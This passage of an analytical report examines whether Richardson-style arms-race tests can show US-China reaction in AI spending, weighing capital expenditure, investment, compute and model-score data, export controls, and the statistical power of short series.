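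Extending the data to 2003 considerably weakened the evidence for an arms race between India and Pakistan. Dunne and Smith could restore the relationship only by allowing for a break in 1996, after which India's spending rose steadily relative to its old ratio to Pakistan's. Smith places the breakdown after 1997, about when both countries became nuclear powers. Preparing for the 1998 nuclear tests may have changed how each country thought about conventional forces, but Hou objects that allowing for the break is ad hoc and has no theory behind it. Hou's own tests still point to an enduring arms race after allowing for a break.

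Other studies of the same rivalry reached quite different results. Saadet Deger and Somnath Sen, using data for 1960 to 1985, found that Pakistan reacted weakly to Indian spending and that India did not react significantly to Pakistan's. They suspected that the race was "more a matter of political rhetoric" than something the spending figures supported. The reaction may have been one-sided because India was much larger and had also lost a war with China in 1962, after which its military spending rose sharply. A model containing only India and Pakistan has to count China's effect as part of India's grievance.

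Ido Oren found that between 1947 and 1990, India and Pakistan each spent more on their militaries when the other behaved more aggressively, but less when the other's military spending rose. He concluded that perceived intentions mattered more than military power. The negative coefficients on the rival's spending would fail Richardson's test, even though the two countries were clearly responding to each other. As with the American budget after Afghanistan, a rival's conduct seems to have mattered more than its spending.

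### What the surveys conclude

Studies of larger groups of countries also found mixed results. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly described as being in arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. The rest showed some connection, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) applied causality tests to potential adversaries in poorer countries. Some pairs seemed to be racing, while others seemed to set their budgets independently.

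Dunne and colleagues studied average behaviour across a much larger sample of 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Spending by a country's rivals had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. Spending by the wider group of countries that affected its security, mostly its neighbours, had a clear positive effect. They suggest that governments may want to keep up with the latest equipment their neighbours buy, whether or not those neighbours threaten them. Such imitation without hostility would not count as an arms race. An average over so many countries could still hide strong reactions between a few pairs.

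According to Smith, most surveys of this research find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that theory gives little reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant over time, because governments change, alliances form and new weapons arrive. They also warn against studying two countries without the wider strategic setting, and against concentrating on races in which both sides buy more of the same thing just because those are easier to estimate.

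A negative result is hard to interpret. A reaction coefficient near zero may mean that the countries are not reacting to each other, or that the researcher chose the wrong measure of arms, the wrong delay or the wrong years. Defenders of the arms-race account can therefore always attribute such a result to the researcher's choices.

A positive result has the opposite weakness, because researchers can keep changing the test, as Smith warns. Suppose a researcher has three measures of spending, three possible delays and two starting years, and can include national income or leave it out. That makes 36 versions of the test. If the countries were not reacting at all and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level is about 84%. Versions based on the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it would still be far above 5%. A reader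 who sees only the successful version cannot know how many others failed. Dunne and Smith follow a better practice in their paper on Granger causality, which reports 28 tests of the link between American military spending and GDP. Of these, 24 were significant at the lenient 10% level, but only six at the strict 1% level.

### When a bigger build-up pays better

Richardson's straight lines fit a world in which each addition to a country's arms is worth about as much as the one before, or less. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argue that this no longer describes modern weapons well, since they depend increasingly on information, electronics, computers and software. Software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so a large programme can get much more for its money than a small one. They argue that, because of these increasing returns, Richardson's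 model should no longer be the standard way to think about arms races.

Suppose a weapons programme has such high fixed costs that a medium-sized one is never worth having. Each country holds 10 units if its rival holds fewer than 30, and 60 units if its rival holds more. Two countries that both start at 10 will stay there, as will two that both start at 60. Richardson's two lines can cross only once, so his model allows only one resting point. Brito and Intriligator show that both countries can be better off at the lower resting point, and that an arms control agreement could move them to it. In this example, the agreement would need little enforcement once both countries had reached 10 units, because neither would want to build more while its rival stayed there.

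In the same case, a regression's result would depend almost entirely on which years were in the data, as it partly did for India and Pakistan. While both countries are at 10, or both at 60, neither responds to a small change by the other, so the estimated reaction coefficient is close to zero. If the data include the years when they jumped from 10 to 60, the coefficient becomes very large.

Brito and Intriligator's description seems to suit AI well, since a model costs much more to develop than to copy. They also expect increasing returns to encourage rivals to specialise and even to sell each other weapons, which resembles the United States allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. But returns in AI may not keep increasing. Arbel and Tokson, as noted earlier, expect them to diminish, in which case Richardson's straight lines might be a reasonable approximation. Intriligator and Brito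 (2000) add in *Arms Races* that future models of arms races must allow for rivals who make sophisticated projections of each other's weapons. This is especially relevant to data centres because they take so long to plan.

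## Choosing figures for AI investment, compute and state spending

A researcher's choice of measure can decide the result of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. It also found a gap of only 2.7% between the performance of the best American and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A researcher who looked only at investment would conclude that China is hardly competing, even though its best models perform almost as well as American ones.

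Richardson's equations require one data series for each country. Both series should use the same definition, cover many years and record things that somebody decided to build. No AI figure meets all three conditions well, so a researcher has to combine several and know what each leaves out.

### What companies spend and raise

Capital expenditure is the closest equivalent in AI to a military build-up, because it pays for data centres and chips. Most of the big American cloud companies and their Chinese counterparts, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are publicly listed and regularly publish this spending, in accounts that go back well before ChatGPT. *US vs. China*, by the investment firm Capital Group, puts the American total at $425 billion in 2025 and $791 billion in 2026, and the Chinese total at $57 billion and $118 billion. These are estimates from the end of July, so the 2026 figures are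 partly forecasts. Researchers should treat them as a starting point and check them against the companies' own filings. They can't do this for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because it is a private company, and Capital Group relies on Bloomberg's reporting for its spending.

These totals also include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they count spending by the owner's nationality instead of the asset's location. Google's planned $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany and Microsoft's pledged $17.5 billion for India both count as American. When a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre, the rent is an operating expense and does not appear in its capital expenditure. If an American company owns the data centre, those chips add to the American total.

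Stanford HAI's figures for private investment come from the data firm Quid and go back to 2013. They cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. In 2025 this investment rose by 160.2% in the United States and 32.2% in China. The figures leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on AI from their own profits, and a few large deals can dominate them. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round equals 14% of the American total for the year. Quid records money when a company raises it, though the company may take years to spend it.

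Adding private investment to capital expenditure would count some money twice, since AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting data centres that cloud companies have built. Stanford HAI also gives a broader worldwide total of $581.7 billion for 2025, but this suits the test even less because $214.4 billion of it is mergers and acquisitions, and buying a company doesn't add any chips.

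### State funding

The American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese government guidance funds, which are investment funds that the state sets up to support its priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The Chinese total is about nine times the American one, but it covers 24 years rather than 12. The yearly averages are about $7.7 billion and $1.7 billion, a ratio of 4.5. The totals also cover different kinds of funding. Guidance funds buy stakes in companies with the aim of making a profit, whereas a government does not expect to get a grant back. Any defence contracts in the American total should be counted under military AI, which needs its own figures.

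Announced sums are even less reliable. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House, a private plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. On 6 March, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Neither announcement shows when anyone spent the money, or whether they did, so the six-week gap doesn't establish that Chinese spending reacted to American spending. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) lists further Chinese plans, including an $8 billion national AI industry fund and an $11 billion technology fund from the state-owned bank ICBC. A researcher who added these sums together might count the same money more than once.

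Local governments provide about 80% of China's state support for industry, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, so the central budget would miss most of it. About a third of the industries that receive local support get it for only one year, while about a quarter get it for more than a decade. A data series on Chinese state spending would therefore have to combine many local budgets and funds, and it would still leave out cheap loans from state banks.

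### Counting chips

Researchers compare chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Top speed is only a rough guide to useful work. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so developers may get less useful work from them than the conversion implies.

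Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows how much estimation goes into a single number. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the type, size and number of cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably in the buildings, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

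The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Given the interval for Horinger's capacity, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 32, even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact.

Construction dates are also useful because work on a site can begin years before its computing capacity appears. Builders began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei then added nothing for eleven months, before capacity reached 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Because work on the site had begun in 2023, a researcher who assumed that China reacts after a year, and so looked for the cause of the 2026 jump in American moves of 2025, would be looking at the wrong period.

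Estimates of national AI compute vary. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly five. It also cites a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. *America and China*, by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts the overall ratio at roughly seven.

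China's official figure, from a national conference on computing power, is 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about a thousandth of an exaflop, so it equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Mistakenly using the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, would give only 400,000.

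All these figures depend on whether the researcher counts chips by where they are or by who uses them. Chinese users rent computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. That may rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s, according to Cottier and Bye's figures. A count of chips inside China would therefore miss more computing power than those Huawei chips provide.

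### Compute used in training

Epoch AI also estimates how many operations developers used to train individual models, and states how confident it is in each estimate. The Chinese figures are often more reliable. Epoch AI is confident that DeepSeek-V3.1 took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, but it calls its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 speculative. It gives no estimate for many recent American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. American companies usually keep such details secret, while Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download.

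Public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high, according to Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. He wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that laboratories keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*.

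An error like this matters more if it changes over time. If outsiders had always estimated twice the true American figure, the ratio between the countries would be wrong but the American growth rate would be right. But suppose true American compute went from 10 to 20 to 40, while outsiders assumed it tripled each time and estimated 10, 30 and 90. The estimates would exaggerate American growth, and a test might find that China reacted, or failed to react, to growth that never happened.

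### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models. American models have held the top score since 2023. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This comparison covers models released up to December 2025. In November 2026, Wang put the lag at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it could reach nine months.

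Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones. This gap is easy to confuse with the figures above because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but it compares ways of releasing a model, not countries.

The choice of benchmarks can change who appears to be ahead. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Combining benchmarks helps, but the resulting scores are still uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores about 145 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 140 to 153. That range runs from about as good as DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025,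 to slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December.

Lags can also differ greatly between models and hardware, and China is much further behind in its largest data centres than in its models. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. The Chinese site at Horinger reached that size two years later, and only a couple of other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

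A lag in months is also awkward to use in a reaction test, which needs a separate figure for each country. Each country's best score to date would work better, though diffusion could raise China's score without any change in what either country was building.

### Choices that can change the verdict

Capital Group's figures can support the claim that America is pulling away from China or that China is catching up. Between 2025 and 2026, the American lead in capital expenditure grows from $368 billion to $673 billion, but the ratio of American to Chinese spending falls from 7.5 to 6.7. The ratio is usually more informative in a fast-growing industry, because if both countries double their spending, the gap doubles even though neither has gained on the other. But ratios can conflict too. In private investment, the American lead was nearly 12 to one in 2024, according to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues,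 and 23 to one a year later.

Including state money greatly narrows the American lead in AI funding. Between 2013 and 2025, American AI companies attracted $757.3 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7. Adding $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants and $184 billion from Chinese guidance funds lowers the ratio to about 2.5. The periods do not match, so this is only a rough illustration. Combined spending would also be a poor series for testing, because it mixes money from governments, which might be responding to a rival state, with money from investors, who mostly want a return.

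Richardson's equations describe stocks of arms, meaning what each country has, but most AI figures are flows, meaning what it spends in a year. The two can look very different. For example, more than a third of all American private investment in AI since 2013 came in 2025. A flow also includes the cost of replacing old equipment. If a country has 100,000 chips and a quarter of them become useless each year, it has to buy 25,000 a year just to keep the same number, so it could spend heavily without any build-up.

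Prices also complicate the comparison, because a dollar buys more construction and labour in China than in the United States. Suppose it buys twice as much. Chinese companies still do not get foreign chips at half price, so only the rest of their spending should be doubled. If chips make up 60% of China's $118 billion in capital expenditure, this gives about $165 billion, compared with $236 billion if all of it were doubled. Spending on Chinese chips could even need a downward adjustment, because Epoch AI expects developers who use them to pay a cost penalty.

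A researcher who only needs growth rates can avoid most of the problems of currency conversion by measuring Chinese spending in yuan and American spending in dollars, and adjusting each for inflation. If Chinese spending were converted to dollars, a 5% fall in the yuan would look like a 5% cut in spending.

Spending is also a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1, yet their scores are almost the same, partly because R1 is a reasoning model. An arms race test measures how hard each country is trying, so spending and compute should come before model scores, which depend on skill and copying as well as effort.

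### Chips that China could not buy

Another weakness of the Chinese figures is that they partly depend on American policy. Export controls can keep Chinese spending on chips low however much companies want to compete.

Domestic production cannot yet fill the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A major reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a ratio it expects to fall to 11 in 2028.

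Export controls are only part of the explanation. A commentary in Caixin Global says they make chips hard to obtain, but it also cites cautious Chinese investors, weak demand after a long property slump, and low wages, which give employers less reason to replace workers with AI. These other factors would hold back spending even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted. Still, the amount of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad suggests that demand for it is strong.

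A limit on supply can hide a reaction. Suppose American spending goes from 100 to 200, 300 and 400 over four years, and Chinese companies want to spend a fifth as much, or 20, 40, 60 and 80. If they can never buy more than 40 worth of chips, their actual spending is 20, 40, 40 and 40. A straight line fitted to those figures gives an estimated reaction of 0.06, less than a third of the true 0.2. In the last three years alone, China would not seem to be reacting at all.

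Lifting the limit causes the opposite mistake. If American spending reaches 500 in the fifth year and Chinese companies can suddenly buy whatever they want, their spending jumps by 60, from 40 to 100. American spending rose by 100 that year, so the reaction appears to be 0.6, three times the true figure. Real changes could be as abrupt. If the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A test that ignored the change in American rules would wrongly attribute the increase to Chinese ambition.

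Statistical methods can account for the limit that export controls place on Chinese chip purchases, but researchers need to know when the limit applied. They should therefore keep a dated list of changes to the controls next to the Chinese figures. Land clearing and new buildings can also be useful evidence, because a company can start them before it has any chips. This evidence is imperfect, since a company that expects never to get the chips may not build at all.

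### A recommended set of series

Capital expenditure should be the main series. The researcher should commit to it before running any test, and use the other series to check and help explain the result.

| Series | How to measure it | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies | Company filings, in each country's own currency and adjusted for inflation | It is the closest to a decision to build, and it goes back far enough to test |
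| Compute available to each country's developers | H100-equivalents with their margins of error, counting rented chips in the user's country | It measures what the money bought, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad |
| Private investment in AI companies | Quid's yearly totals for the United States, China and Europe | It starts in 2013, and Europe provides a comparison from outside the rivalry |
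| State funding | Money that central and local governments have paid out, separate from company money | Governments are more likely than companies to be responding to a rival state |
| Best model score in each country | Epoch Capabilities Index | If Chinese scores rise faster than Chinese compute, copying or better methods may be the reason |
| Changes to export controls | A dated list of what Chinese companies could and could not buy | It separates a lack of chips from a lack of interest |

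Training compute is better left out of the main test. It would be a good measure if companies published it, but too many of the American figures are missing or speculative, and Kaplan's statement suggests that some of the remaining estimates may be too high. The series for compute and model scores are also short, since Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres begins in 2024 and its comparison of American and Chinese models begins in 2023. For now, they can be used to check a result based on capital expenditure, but not to replace it.

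## Running the test on investment and compute

There appears to be no published estimate of how strongly the United States and China react to each other in AI spending, patents or compute. The closest substitute concerns research papers. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) applies Granger tests to countries' yearly shares of the world's AI publications. Past American shares helped to predict China's share. If they had no predictive value, a result at least that strong would occur about 1.7% of the time. For Chinese shares predicting the American share, the figure was 6.1%, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

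These results are weaker than they look because Hung ran 12 tests, checking whether the share of China, the United States, the European Union or India predicted each of the others. Even if no share predicted any other, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.42%. None of the 12 results meets that threshold, and Hung treats them only as ideas for further research.

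Comparing shares can also make it look as if one country has reacted to the other when it hasn't. Suppose the United States and China each publish 100 of the world's 500 AI papers, a share of 20% each. If China then publishes 225 and every other country's output stays the same, China's share rises to 36% and America's falls to 16%.

Other studies of the two countries do not measure whether one reacts to the other. *AI Patents in the United States and China* documents rapid growth in both countries' patenting and convergence in the kinds of AI they patent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) fits a separate growth curve to each country's number of AI agents between 2014 and 2023. Each curve depends only on time, so the model cannot show whether one country affects the other. A 2024 book from SETA, a Turkish think tank, does consider action and reaction as an explanation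 of arming, alongside domestic politics and the pull of technology. It takes all three explanations from the scholar Barry Buzan.

### What two years of spending can show

There is no estimate to report, but the best available spending figures illustrate the problem. In Capital Group's figures, spending by American companies rises 86%, from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and spending by Chinese companies rises 107%, from $57 billion to $118 billion. The gap in dollars nearly doubles, but Chinese spending stays close to a seventh of the American level.

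Dividing one country's spending growth by the other's can't show whether their companies are reacting to each other. Dividing 107 by 86 would give a Chinese increase of 1.24% for every 1% that American companies add, and dividing the other way would give an American reaction of 0.80. These two ratios always multiply to exactly 1, which in Richardson's model is the border between a race that levels off and one that runs away. The method would therefore put any two growing industries on that border, even if neither responded to the other.

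Calculating a real reaction coefficient requires knowing what Chinese companies would have spent in 2026 if American spending had stayed at $425 billion. Nobody can observe that, and the published figures are consistent with every row of this table.

| Chinese spending if American spending had not risen | Amount due to reaction | Reaction to each extra American dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $57 billion | $61 billion | 0.17 |
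| $100 billion | $18 billion | 0.05 |
| $118 billion | nothing | 0 |
| $130 billion | minus $12 billion | −0.03 |

In the last row, American growth discourages Chinese companies.

Dividing Chinese growth by US growth also gives very different results depending on which companies are included. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In the same quarter, Tencent's capital expenditure rose from 13.0 billion to 81.4 billion yuan and Alibaba's reached 50.5 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). Alibaba's spending grew by 60%, which on its own would give a "reaction" of about 0.7. Adding Tencent raises the growth rate to 197% and the reaction to 2.3.

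### A full test

Two yearly totals supply a single growth rate for each country, but listed companies also publish quarterly accounts. There are 15 quarters between the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and September 2026. With quarterly growth rates, the equation for China could be

*c*ₜ = α + β₁*u*ₜ₋₁ + β₂*u*ₜ₋₂ + β₃*u*ₜ₋₃ + β₄*u*ₜ₋₄ + γ*c*ₜ₋₁ + δ*s*ₜ + θ*r*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *c* is the growth of Chinese capital expenditure, *u* is the growth of American capital expenditure, *s* is the supply of chips to Chinese companies, *r* is the growth of those companies' AI revenue, and *e* is everything else. The four β coefficients measure Chinese reactions to American growth one, two, three and four quarters earlier. If they add up to 0.3 and γ is 0.25, a lasting 10-point increase in American growth eventually raises Chinese growth by 10 × 0.3/(1 − 0.25), or 4 points. A second equation,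 with the countries swapped, measures American reactions to Chinese growth. The two countries appear to be reacting to each other only if the β coefficients are clearly positive in both equations.

Quarterly spending is volatile. Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, 75% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). Its September figure was 60% higher than a year earlier but 26% lower than the previous quarter. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier removes seasonal patterns. But consecutive annual comparisons share three of their four quarterly changes, so 15 of them contain much less information than 15 separate observations. Seasonally adjusted quarterly changes are therefore better for the main test, with the annual comparison as a check.

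Companies also spend money after deciding to, sometimes years later, and they can pay for equipment before it arrives. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the September quarter but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing power, which implies prepayments of about 86 billion. A researcher can get closer to the decision by using the spending forecasts that American companies give investors every quarter. Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 forecast of the four big American spenders at over $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. A large increase in these forecasts soon after a Chinese announcement, with no similar increase at other times, would be better evidence of a reaction than spending the companies had committed to long before.

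Controlling for chip supply requires the dates of rule changes. For example, on 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Large data centres also need a licence to provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Without this control, a later fall in Chinese spending could look like discouragement.

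Price changes should be counted as a supply factor. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Fortune (2026) in April that components and memory chips had become very expensive, and Alibaba cites more expensive chip components as one reason for its own higher spending. If prices rise by 20% everywhere and companies in both countries buy the same amount as before, spending rises by 20% in both, which could be mistaken in a careless test for the two countries reacting to each other. Adjusted for a 20% price rise, Alibaba's 60% spending growth would be 33%.

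AI revenue is harder to control for because revenue and spending each raise the other. *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in the third quarter of 2026, while its parent company's capital expenditure rose by 114%. The spending may partly reflect demand, but it also raises revenue, because cloud companies can only sell computing power they have already built. The equation therefore uses the previous quarter's revenue. Orders that customers have signed but not yet received would be even better where companies publish them. Microsoft had $677 billion of these, up 73% in a year.

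The cash that companies have left corresponds naturally to Richardson's fatigue term. According to Fitzgerald, the four American companies' free cash flow fell by 70%, to $62.4 billion, over the year to September. A longer series that included free cash flow could show whether companies slow their investment as the burden grows.

The researcher should also settle the number of tests before looking at the results. Testing four delays in each direction separately makes eight tests, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% threshold to 0.625%. Testing the four β coefficients together takes only one test in each direction and so requires a smaller correction. The researcher can then report every other version as a check.

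### How little a short series can reveal

Two short series can be strongly correlated by chance even if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlation needed to pass the test at the 5% level, ignoring the other variables in the equation. The last column gives the approximate chance of passing if the true correlation between one country's growth and the other's earlier growth is 0.4, a fairly strong reaction for data this noisy.

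| Observations | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 31% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 47 | 0.29 | 80% |

With the 15 quarters of data since ChatGPT's release, a researcher would miss a reaction of this size about seven times in ten. An 80% chance of finding it would require 47 quarters, or nearly 12 years. Figures from before 2023 would lengthen the series, but few companies were building data centres for chatbots then, and the India-Pakistan studies showed that a relationship found in older data can stop holding when the rivalry changes.

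With 15 quarters of data, the eight-test correction raises the correlation needed from 0.51 to about 0.67. Estimating one β coefficient alongside the seven other unknowns in the equation would, on its own, raise it by about the same amount. The compute data cover even fewer quarters. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres begins in 2024, so it covers at most 11 quarters up to September 2026 and requires a correlation of 0.60 before any correction.

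When a series is short, the reactions found to be statistically significant are overestimated. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the researcher has ten observations, only estimates above 0.63 are significant, so each one overstates the true correlation by more than half. A striking early estimate of a US-China reaction would probably shrink as more quarters of data came in.

Using individual companies instead of national totals helps only modestly, because growth rates of companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together. Seven companies over 15 quarters give 105 observations. If the growth rates of any two have a correlation of 0.5 in a given quarter, the seven supply only as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent companies. The 105 observations are then worth about 26 independent ones, compared with 15 from national totals.

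### Separating reaction from common causes

Because the main test has so little statistical power, much depends on *placebo checks*, which look for the same pattern in cases where a US-China reaction could not have produced it. If the pattern appears there too, something else probably causes it.

One check compares how an American company responds to its domestic competitors with how it responds to Chinese ones. The researcher would try to predict Microsoft's growth from the earlier growth of Amazon, Google and Meta, then from that of Alibaba and Tencent, and repeat this for each American company. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but the American companies do move closely together. Tech Brew's *Big Tech doubles down on AI spending amid bubble fears* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending estimates in the same round of results in October 2025.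 Tech Brew's *Big tech’s AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026) reports that the same three and Amazon all announced bigger budgets the following April, taking their combined plans for 2026 to as much as $725 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure was up 118% from a year earlier at Amazon, 114% at Google and 80% at Meta, and had more than doubled at Microsoft. The two Chinese companies' growth rates, 60% and 527%, bear little resemblance to the American rates or to each other. One quarter is weak evidence, particularly because Tencent had spent so little a year before. The American companies also share electricity markets, interest rates and chip suppliers, so their spending would move together to some extent even if each ignored the others.

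*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began spending much more heavily on AI in 2023, while Apple made no comparable jump. Apple is also American and would have as much reason to worry about China, but it does not rent out computing power to other companies. This suggests that a company's line of business influences its AI spending more than its nationality does, although a single exception is weak evidence.

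Countries outside the rivalry provide another check. If European, Japanese and Korean companies had raised their AI spending by 80% in 2026, the rivalry could explain only about 6 percentage points of America's 86% growth and 27 of China's 107%. There seems to be only patchy data for these countries, with no capital expenditure series that matches the American and Chinese ones. The European Union planned to invest 20 billion euros in large AI computing centres in the same year as several big Chinese plans, according to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues. Such a plan might be a response to American and Chinese spending, so third countries are an imperfect comparison.

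Trends that change at the same time can misleadingly suggest a common cause. A common cause should at least explain the direction of each country's change. In Hung's publication data, the trends of China, the European Union and India all changed around 2012, when deep learning began to transform the field, but for China the change marked the end of its first period of expansion. China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, while India's rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

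One easy placebo test is to replace past American growth in the equation with future American growth, which Chinese companies could not have seen. If future growth predicts Chinese spending just as well, the original result probably reflects a shared cause or good forecasting. A second placebo test uses Amazon's spending, which was $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion. If Chinese AI spending predicts the rest of Amazon's spending as well as it predicts the cloud part, the researcher should distrust both results.

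### What companies say they are spending for

Executives mostly cite customers and competitors to explain their spending. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's October earnings call, where the company said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Google spoke of supporting its investments in AI. Neither company mentions China in the passages Fitzgerald quotes, and he counts no mentions of superintelligence by either.

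Fear of falling behind is another recurring reason. Capital Brief quoted Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, telling investors worried about the cost that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He didn't name a rival in that sentence. In February 2026, when Alphabet announced that it might double its spending, Pichai described a brutal pace of competition, according to Fortune (2026). The competitors Fortune lists, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, are all American.

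This fear can make a company build even when the investment does not pay for itself. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It gives a simple condition for an investment to pay:

AI revenue ≥ CapEx/*L* + Opex + *rK*

*L* is how many years the equipment lasts, Opex is the yearly cost of running it, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the cost of that capital. Suppose a company spends 60 on equipment that lasts six years, costs 5 a year to run and has to earn 10% on the money invested. It needs revenue of 10 + 5 + 6, or 21 a year. If it expects only 18, it loses 3 a year by building. But it would lose 5 a year by not building if customers who bring in that much profit would otherwise leave for another cloud provider. Several companies reasoning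 this way could drive up one another's spending even without a foreign rival.

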